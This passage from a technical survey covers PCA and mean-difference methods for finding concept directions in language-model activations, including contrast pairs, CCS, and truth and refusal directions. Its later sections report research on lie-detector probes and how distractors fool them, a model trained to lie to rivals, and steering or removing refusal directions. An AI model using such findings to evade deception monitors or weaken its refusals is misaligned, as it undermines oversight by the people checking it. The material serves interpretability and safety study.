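The language of a text is another large source of variation, and sometimes it is the subject of the study. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran pooled PCA on sentences and their translations to find a direction that controls which language a model writes in. The method kept 150 components and used the language labels to choose the one that best separated the two languages relative to the spread within each. Srivastav did not assume that this would be PC1, even though language was the main planned difference between the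 texts.

### Pair differences and the centring trap

The two texts in a good contrast pair have the same topic, length and format, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the nuisance variation those properties contribute.

In the earlier example with a nuisance variance of 9, suppose the two texts in a pair share 7 of the 9, and the other 2 is specific to each text. The shared part cancels in the differences, leaving a nuisance variance of 2 + 2 = 4. Noise along the concept axis has a variance of 2, one unit from each text. Every difference also contains the full concept shift of length 4, so the average squared value along the concept axis is 16 + 2 = 18, which is now well above the nuisance variance of 4.

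Standard PCA software subtracts the mean before computing directions. If every difference is "with the concept minus without", that mean is the concept shift, so centring removes it. Only 2 units of variance then remain along the concept axis, compared with 4 for the nuisance, so PC1 is the nuisance direction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that if all the differences were identical, centring would leave nothing and PC1 would be undefined.

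Centring can be kept from removing the mean difference between paired activations in several ways. *Representation Engineering* multiplies every second difference by −1, which brings the mean close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. Giving the differences random signs has nearly the same effect. Uncentred PCA also avoids the problem, as does subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its members.

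Pairing texts at random also avoids the trap, but it loses the main benefit of pairs, which is cancelling nuisance variation. If C is the covariance matrix of the pooled activations, the difference between the activations of two independently drawn texts has covariance 2C. PCA on these differences therefore gives the same components as PCA on the pooled activations, including any nuisance components.

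This problem has affected working software. vgel's *representation engineering* describes repeng, a steering toolkit that applies PCA to positive-minus-negative differences. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad used it with one fixed positive prompt, "Tell me about oceans", and a varying list of negative ones. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer with PC1 of the negative prompts alone, so it contained nothing specific to oceans. Directions from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for difference in means. The bug report covers only fixed positive prompts, but centring removes the average difference whenever all pairs are subtracted in the same order. IBM fixed a bug in the PCA centring of its *Activation Steering* library in July 2025 and made a pairwise method the default the following month.

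"PCA" can therefore mean quite different things in steering research. The table also includes EasySteer, a toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025); *Steering Awareness* (2025), which compares several extraction methods; and *Where Steering Signals Come From*, by Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026).

| Source | Input to PCA | Does the average difference survive? |
|---|---|---|
| *Representation Engineering* | Pair differences with alternating signs | Yes |
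| *SteeringSafety* | Both classes pooled, or random pair differences | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, "PCA" | Positive examples minus their own mean | No |
| Wu and colleagues, "LAT" | Random pair differences, scaled to length one | Yes |
| Im and Li | Pair differences in a fixed order | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Pair differences in a fixed order, centred | No |
| bamdad, on repeng's `pca_diff` | Pair differences in a fixed order, centred | No |
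| Xu and colleagues, "Center PCA" | Both members of each pair minus their midpoint | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, "Diff PCA" | Pair differences in a fixed order | Only without centring |
| *Steering Awareness* | Concept activations minus a baseline | Yes, unless the software centres again |

Centred differences can still reveal a concept if some pairs express it much more strongly than others. If the standard deviation of the shift across pairs is half its average size, this adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the variance along the concept axis, raising it to 6, above the nuisance variance of 4. That may be why software with this flaw often produces vectors that work.

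### How many examples PCA needs

A model's activations often have thousands of coordinates, while a researcher may have only a few hundred texts. Suppose the noise has variance one in every direction, and one direction has extra variance ℓ, the signal. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. A standard result in random matrix theory says that when both numbers are large, PC1 of the sample is essentially unrelated to the true direction if ℓ is below √γ. Above that threshold, the cosine between them satisfies

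cos² = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

With 4,096 dimensions and 256 samples, γ is 16 and the threshold is 4. A signal of 8 is twice the threshold but gives a cosine of only 0.5, so three quarters of PC1's squared length lies in irrelevant directions.

In the running example, the extra variance along the concept axis is p(1 − p)|δ|² = 4, which equals the threshold. With 256 texts, pooled PCA would fail to recover this concept even if there were no nuisance.

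Difference in means does better because it uses the labels. Each class average comes from 128 texts, so the difference between the averages has noise of variance 1/128 + 1/128 = 1/64 in every coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, the noise has a squared length of 64, compared with 16 for the concept, so the squared cosine is 16/80 and the cosine is 0.45. In general, for two equal classes, difference in means has cos² = 1/(1 + γ/ℓ). The PCA formula multiplies this by (1 − γ/ℓ²) because PCA doesn't use the labels, and that factor matters only for weak signals.

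| Signal ℓ | Cosine for pooled PCA | Cosine for difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only a rough guide. They are still a reason to be cautious about the advice in *Representation Engineering* that 5 to 128 examples are usually enough. That many could be enough if the concept shifts activations by a very large amount, or if the paired examples differ in almost nothing else. Sample size was much less of a problem for Srivastav, who used 20,000 sentence pairs to find directions in a model with 2,048 dimensions.

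A weak component can change between runs on identical data. bamdad found that repeng used a randomised PCA algorithm without fixing its starting point. Directions for strong concepts were stable, but for weak or abstract concepts the cosine similarity between directions from different runs was only 0.52 to 0.90.

### PCA against difference in means

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving each negative activation onto its positive partner, measured by average squared distance. This follows because a mean minimises squared error, and it doesn't guarantee that the vector will change behaviour the most.

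Difference in means also did best in their experiments. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as corrigibility and wealth-seeking. The average probability of the target answer was 71% with difference in means, 56% with a classifier, and 53% with either pooled PCA or PCA on pair differences. On the corrigibility questions, adding the pooled PCA vector gave a probability of 63.9% and subtracting it gave 63.1%, so the vector had almost no effect. With difference in means, the probabilities were 85.7% and 24.3%.

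Part of this gap may come from the length of the vectors. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length one and multiplied them by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. A vector that is too short could fail even if it points in the right direction. But length can't be the whole explanation, because their plots for corrigibility show that the two classes differ along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA direction.

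Later comparisons are more mixed. Xu and colleagues tried to make two models more truthful on TruthfulQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while difference in means raised it to 56.8%. PCA did slightly worse than difference in means on open-ended questions with Llama, and on both kinds of question with a smaller Qwen model.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) also found that neither PCA nor difference in means was consistently better at steering models towards personality traits. PCA scored higher with Llama 3.1 8B (79.6 against 75.2) and Qwen3 8B (81.2 against 77.2), but lower with Gemma 2 9B (72.7 against 77.2). However, their PCA baseline could use several components, and they tuned its settings for each concept.

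Srivastav compared PCA with difference in means, matching the size of the change to the activations to correct for vector length. In a small Qwen model, the PCA direction switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for difference in means. From Chinese to English, the figures were 47.5% and 25.2%. Srivastav cautions that PCA won't always do better, and the PCA direction tested here was the best of 150 components, chosen using labels. A component chosen this way may work well because it leaves out smaller differences between the two sets of texts that the mean difference includes. The result supports using PCA to generate candidates, but not preferring PC1 by default.

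### Contrastive PCA

When a nuisance is too large, a researcher can use a second dataset to identify it. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, look for directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. If the covariance matrices are C_X for the target and C_Y for the background, the first contrastive component is the unit vector v that maximises

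v′(C_X − αC_Y)v

The parameter α sets the penalty for background variance. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA, and when α is extremely large it is restricted to directions in which the background doesn't vary.

In the running example, ordinary PCA fails because the nuisance has variance 9 and the concept axis has variance 5. Suppose the background contains only texts without the concept, but with the same nuisance. Its variance is 9 along the nuisance and 1 along the concept axis. With α = 1, the nuisance scores 9 − 9 = 0 and the concept axis scores 5 − 1 = 4. The concept axis scores higher than the nuisance for any α above 0.5.

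Abid and colleagues show this with images of handwritten zeros and ones over photographs of grass. The first two ordinary principal components mostly reflect the grass and don't separate the digits. With other grass images as the background and α = 2, the zeros and ones form two clusters. Photographs of bicycles or sky work similarly well as the background, so it need not match the grass exactly.

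The background must still be chosen well. If it contained the same mixture of texts with and without the concept, the method would penalise the concept as heavily as the nuisance. The choice of α matters too. Abid and colleagues try 40 values, group those that give similar results, and show the user a few different plots. This is useful for exploration, but someone who picks the plot that best shows the expected concept needs to check the result on new data.

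Xenos and colleagues adapted the idea to steering, using texts about other concepts as the background. They subtract the average variation of the other classes from that of the target class and keep the directions where the most variation remains. They then project the target's average displacement from all the classes onto those directions.

One test of whether filtering removes confounds used ten concepts from *AxBench*, with training texts chosen so that about 90% had one topic. The unfiltered displacement then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.071 and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 achieved by removing the known topic direction. Class means therefore don't protect against a confound that differs between the classes. But penalising variation shared with other concepts could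 also remove part of the concept itself. Fear and anger, for example, may share a component of arousal.

### Reading a property and controlling behaviour

A direction that detects a property in a model's activations may have little effect when used to steer the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested both uses on two Gemma 2 models. For detection, they report AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, an LLM judge rated how well each response included the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

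| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA on random pair differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The classifier detected concepts as well as difference in means did, but it was the worst of these methods at steering. One possible reason, illustrated by the example with coordinates A and B, is that a classifier can use a coordinate only to cancel noise, and pushing a model's activations along that coordinate moves them away from both classes. These methods also scored far lower on steering than asking the model to include the concept did.

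Besides steering, *Representation Engineering* describes two further tests of a direction. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it afterwards tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.

Srivastav pushed a Qwen model along the language axis at layer 18, and 99.4% of the characters in its output were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a random push of the same size. This is strong evidence that the axis affects language. Srivastav also removed the axis from a model that was writing in Chinese. Removal in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 89%, but removal at the last layer lowered it to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the axis is a useful part of how the model represents language, but probably not the whole of it.

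Steering that controls a behavior can also make the model worse at its task. On 200 simple science questions, moderate steering made the same model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because of badly formatted answers. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

Where a researcher reads the activations also matters. Ye and colleagues kept the intervention the same and varied only the texts and tokens they used to build the steering vectors. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for a behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over all tokens of the answers, even though the answers plainly showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues suggest that the most useful activations come from just before the model acts.

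Activations alone can partly predict whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) divides the squared distance between two classes' mean activations by the total variance within the classes. Across six models and 38 datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' answers. In synthetic data with a known concept direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference between the class means matched that direction.

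This fits the small-sample calculation, where the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of texts determine how accurate the difference in means is. But some of the correlation in real models may be automatic, because Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the effect per multiple of the mean difference. A longer difference therefore means both a higher signal-to-noise ratio and a stronger intervention on the model. Their other main predictor, the average cosine similarity between individual pair differences and the mean difference, doesn't depend on length in this way and predicted the effect almost as well.

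Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the pair differences agreed in direction and the classes were well separated along the steering vector. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering along one direction doesn't show that the model has only one direction for that behaviour.

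## Do unsupervised methods find what a model knows or whatever stands out most?

Many methods for finding a direction need labels, such as statements that people have marked true or false. Labels are less useful when a model knows something that people don't, or when the labelers share a misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model takes to be true from its activations alone, without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

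### Contrast-consistent search and its PCA rival

CCS starts from contrast pairs. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the model's activations for both. One version is true, but CCS uses no labels to indicate which.

The versions also differ in their last word, which is a much more obvious difference. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and treat the "No" versions the same way. Suppose each activation is the sum of the question's content, a vector for the answer word (y or n) and a truth vector (t if the version is true, −t if it is false). Before the subtraction, the difference between the two versions is

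(y − n) + 2st

where s is 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". When half the right answers are "Yes", s averages zero, so removing the averages eliminates y − n and leaves 2st. Centring is safe here because truth changes sign from question to question, unlike in pairs that always run "with the concept minus without".

If 90% of the right answers were "Yes", the subtraction would also remove most of the truth vector, and the variance due to truth would fall to 36% of its value with balanced answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance harms CCS and that Burns and colleagues used only balanced datasets. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the right answers, so the method isn't entirely unsupervised.

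CCS then trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability p of being true. For each pair, with x⁺ for the "Yes" version and x⁻ for the "No" version, the loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, but the confidence term on the right adds a penalty of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

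Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They ran PCA on the normalised differences and counted a PC1 score above zero as "Yes". Neither method identifies which end of its direction means "true", so they reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% and PCA 70.1%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels.

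Scott Emmons noted in 2023 that the PCA method is about 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues largely agree, based on their own experiments in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). PCA achieved 95% of CCS's improvement over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

The similarity is less surprising given the formula for the variance of a difference. If A and B are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions,

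Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

This is large when the scores are far from zero, as the confidence term requires, and have opposite signs, as the consistency term requires. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with each term separately on five datasets. Accuracy was 81–100% with the confidence term alone and 60–70% with the consistency term alone. They found that the confidence term pulls CCS towards the first few principal components.

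### What Farquhar and colleagues proved

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others. The property could be whether the question mentions a cat. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its consistency term is

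[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

and its confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. No loss can be lower, so the probe is optimal, and it answers "Yes" exactly when the question has the property.

The theorem doesn't show that CCS would learn such a probe, or even that a linear probe could compute h from the activations. That depends on which properties are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added properties to the prompts to test whether CCS, PCA and k-means (which here sorts the data into two clusters) would detect them.

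### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The main tests used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, all three methods did well at classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative when the prompts were ordinary. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than chance. PCA and k-means instead identified the added word with high accuracy, and so did CCS from many of its 50 random starting points. A classifier trained with sentiment labels still worked well, so the activations still contained information about sentiment.

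Both versions of a review end with the same random word, so if the word affected both in the same way, its effect would cancel in the difference between their activations. The word must have changed how the activations represented "positive" and "negative".

A more realistic distractor was another person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Agreement with Alice changes sign between the two versions of a review, just as truth does, so subtracting one version from the other preserves both. PC1 then follows whichever varies more. If the two are independent and perpendicular, with no noise, a distractor 10% stronger than truth would lower PC1's accuracy on truth from 100% to 50%.

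In another test, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to identify the topic of texts from DBpedia, an encyclopaedic dataset. Half the texts were about companies. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, although a PCA plot showed separate clusters for companies and other topics.

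Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without planting a distracting feature. On TruthfulQA, the methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt but improved, especially PCA and k-means, when the prompt asked for questions to be interpreted literally. The wording shouldn't matter this much if the methods were detecting what the model knows, and there is no principled way to choose the right prompt.

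The distractors weren't always the most prominent feature. With the random words on DBpedia, Chinchilla's PC1 still separated right from wrong answers, and the random word appeared on PC2. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words than Chinchilla, and Alice's opinion had to appear five times to produce a clear effect.

In the tests where PC1 matched a distractor, it still captured a real feature of the activations, but calling that feature "knowledge" would have been a mistake. "Alice's opinion" may also be the wrong name, since Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might only reflect whether the prompt contains one of the words "positive" and "negative" twice or each of them once.

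Researchers can therefore check the name they give a first component by planting a distractor. They add a property unrelated to the concept to a random half of the examples and rerun the analysis. If PC1 switches to the planted property, the original name depended on nothing stronger being in the data, and the researchers need other evidence that nothing stronger was there. Making the distractor stronger, as Farquhar and colleagues did by repeating Alice's opinion, shows roughly how strong it must be before PC1 switches. If PC1 doesn't switch, the test shows only that it resisted the distractors tried.

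### When several features fit

Distractors also occur naturally. Schouten and Bloem ran the PCA method on Llama 2 7B and read the activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. The table gives the accuracy of individual components of the differences and of their own method at the full stop.

| Dataset | PC1 at the answer | PC1 at the full stop | Best of five components at the full stop | Their method at the full stop |
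|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 56% | PC4, 94% | 93% |
| City locations | 99% | 51% | PC2, 97% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | PC2, 92% | 93% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 87% | PC1, 87% | 89% |

Moving one token to the right shifted truth from PC1 to PC2 or PC4. The proposed alternative, the contrastive eigenproblem, looks for directions in which the difference between the two versions of a question varies much more than the versions themselves. The variances of the separate versions cancel, leaving −2Cov(A, B), so a direction does well only if the two versions tend to score on opposite sides.

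Suppose a nuisance feature has variance 9 in each version and a correlation of 0.7 between them. The difference between versions then has variance 9 + 9 − 2(6.3) = 5.4. Truth, with scores of 1 and −1, has variance 1 in each version and a covariance of −1, so its difference has variance 4. PCA on the differences picks the nuisance because its variance is larger. The contrastive method picks truth because it gives truth a value of 2 and the nuisance −12.6.

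The eigenvalues also show whether more than one feature fits. One eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest on Amazon reviews, but two stood out on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. A researcher can therefore see that there are several candidates, but the method doesn't identify which of them is truth. It would probably not have helped with Alice either, because agreement with Alice also changes sign within each pair.

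### Truth directions

Studies that use labels to check what PCA finds give stronger evidence that models represent truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran PCA on Llama 2 models' activations for simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two components. The first component computed from the city statements also separated true from false statements on other subjects.

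Marks and Tegmark's choice of data helped the top principal components separate true statements from false ones, because they designed each dataset so that little except truth varied. When they read the activations at a statement's last word instead of its full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as "China", whether or not the statements were true. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

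True statements also tend to be more probable text than false ones, so Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where false statements were more probable, which suggests that their truth probes detect more than plausibility.

They then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers by shifting its activations while it labelled Spanish–English translations true or false. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse). In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference in means from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52. However, a difference in means from the likely and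 unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in these translations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the directions influence the model's answers than that they represent truth, and it didn't test PC1 itself.

Negation causes another problem. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, credit Levinstein and Herrmann with showing in 2023 that truth classifiers can fail on statements containing "not". Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions instead of one. In their account, a statement's activation is roughly

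m + τg + τpq

where m is an average, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, while q reverses under negation. Affirmative statements separate along g + q and negated ones along g − q. If g and q are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions are perpendicular, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements is useless on negated ones. If q is longer, the probe does worse than chance.

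This matches Marks and Tegmark's plots of the 13-billion-parameter model. City statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, in perpendicular directions later, and finally in the same direction. Training on both kinds of statement cancels q, and it improved Marks and Tegmark's probes. Schouten and Bloem also recovered separate directions for truth, the truth of the statement without "not", and negation itself.

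### Do truth directions detect lies?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds and on some existing tests of deception. But the probes were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting answers that a model had changed to match the user's opinion. They also failed when a prompt asked for false statements, so a true statement was not what the user expected.

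A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on most of the narrower sets don't find it. But steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along domain-specific directions improved them.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied planted distractors to earlier lie detectors. In one test, examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the third, only the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options are "(13)" and "[11]". They also placed true and false answers under the same role-play prompt, such as one for a flat-earther.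 The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where values below 0.5 mean that the detector tends to rank false answers as more truthful.

| Detector | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA direction from *Representation Engineering* | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Truth probe, adapted to chat | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
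| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The PCA direction almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer higher, possibly because of its training data. The pairs placed the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful. Every "honest" example therefore obeyed its instruction and every "untruthful" one disobeyed, so the labels fit obedience just as well as honesty.

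The new probe's perfect scores are weaker evidence than its 0.98 on role-play, because its training data included correct answers that broke instructions but no characters like those in the role-play test. Passing the planted tests also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.17 on role-play.

If two properties always agree in the training data, labels can't determine which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are identical, so a probe fitted only on those conversations may have learned either. Its AUROC of 0.006 with rivals therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe fitted on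 both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but the prompt stated the bit, so this probe may only have detected a stored copy of it.

Some positive results have survived controls. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception signature that transfers between languages even when honest prompts are padded to the length of deceptive ones. Transfer between model families was weaker under the same control.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, controlled for wording by comparing lies and honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." They computed their deception directions as differences in means between deceptive and honest roles. On Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model, their three main directions separated these lies from honest answers no better than random directions can. They found another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could,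 each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest answers on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

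## Is refusal a single direction?

Researchers have better causal evidence for a refusal direction than for most truth directions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer, then chose the direction that had the most effect on refusal. In every model, the chosen direction largely controlled whether the model refused.

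The refusal direction was calculated as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, but PCA gave nearly the same direction. An earlier forum post about the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, includes PCA plots of the activations for both kinds of instruction. PC1 alone separates the two kinds in the middle and later layers. After a certain layer it also matches the difference in means, as expected when the gap between the classes is the largest source of variation.

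"Refusal is a single direction" can mean that the direction separates the two sets of prompts, that it influences refusal, or that it is the whole of how a model represents refusal. The plots support the claim about separation, and the interventions support the claim about influence. The plots can't show that refusal is one-dimensional, though the forum post calls them strong evidence that it is. Comparing the averages of two sets of prompts gives only one direction, however many dimensions the model uses to represent refusal. The post is more careful about what the direction means, saying that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something that can't be interpreted.

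### Confounds in the prompts

The harmful instructions came from collections written to test safety, such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Such sets can differ in topic, wording and length as well as harmfulness, and the difference in means includes the effects of all of these. Suppose harmfulness shifts the average activation by 4, and wording shifts it by 3 in a perpendicular direction. The difference in means then has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the harmfulness direction. Adding more prompts from the same collections wouldn't remove the shift due to wording, but matching the two sets for wording would.

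In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how much a classifier can rely on such differences. Their classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy, using the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The activation classifiers labelled 63–92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

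These classifiers could rely on any difference in their training data, so their mistakes don't show that the models fail to represent harmfulness. Training the classifiers on matched prompts would test this more fairly.

Vocabulary can separate harmful and harmless prompts even in a model that has learned almost nothing. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed differences in means at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Near the start of training, these separated harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of about 0.9. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early scores to 0.6–0.8, but the final models still scored highly. The report is exploratory and covers only one model, but its results suggest that training adds something more general than vocabulary.

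### Harmfulness, refusal or register?

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two sets could represent either the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful or its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two using cases where the model made a mistake. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn.

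Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful prompts it accepted were closer to those for harmful prompts it refused, but at the end of the whole prompt they were closer to those for harmless prompts it accepted. They therefore took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

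Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction made the model wrongly answer "No". If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have pushed both answers towards "Certainly".

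A reader of the forum summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that saying "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The reply accepted that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. "Refusal" may therefore be too strong a name for the direction, but the test is still good evidence against calling it "harmfulness". *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

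A 2026 forum post argued that the refusal direction mainly tracks register, meaning whether a sentence is a request or a statement. Its author took PC1 of the activation differences between 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. The author then scored 20 sets of four sentences along this direction. A typical set had requests for tutorials on making a bomb and a candle, and statements describing bombs and candles. Register had a much larger effect on the scores than harmfulness, with a partial η² (a factor's share of the variance after setting aside the other factors) of 0.64 compared with 0.08.

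This is weak evidence about the direction Arditi and colleagues found. Fifteen phrase pairs are very few for estimating a principal component of activations, and these pairs use phrases typical of a model's replies, not users' requests. Arditi and colleagues also used instructions for both prompt sets, so a contrast between requests and statements probably explains little of the difference between the sets.

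The author also tried PC1 of the differences between 20 harmful requests and their neutral partners. Harmfulness had even less effect on this direction (0.006, against 0.61 for register). But a difference in means from the same pairs would necessarily score the harmful requests higher on average. PC1 therefore seems to have missed the average difference, perhaps because the software subtracted it when centring the data. Crossing harmfulness with register is still a good design and worth repeating with a difference in means from full prompts.

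### Different refusals, different directions

Comparing several kinds of refusal can reveal dimensions that comparing only two prompt sets can't. In one experiment on Llama 2 7B, posted on a forum, researchers wrote 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each of five types of harm. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from 0.32 for weapons and privacy to 0.79 for self-harm and fraud. Some of the difference between directions could be sampling error. If noise made up half of each vector's squared length, two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

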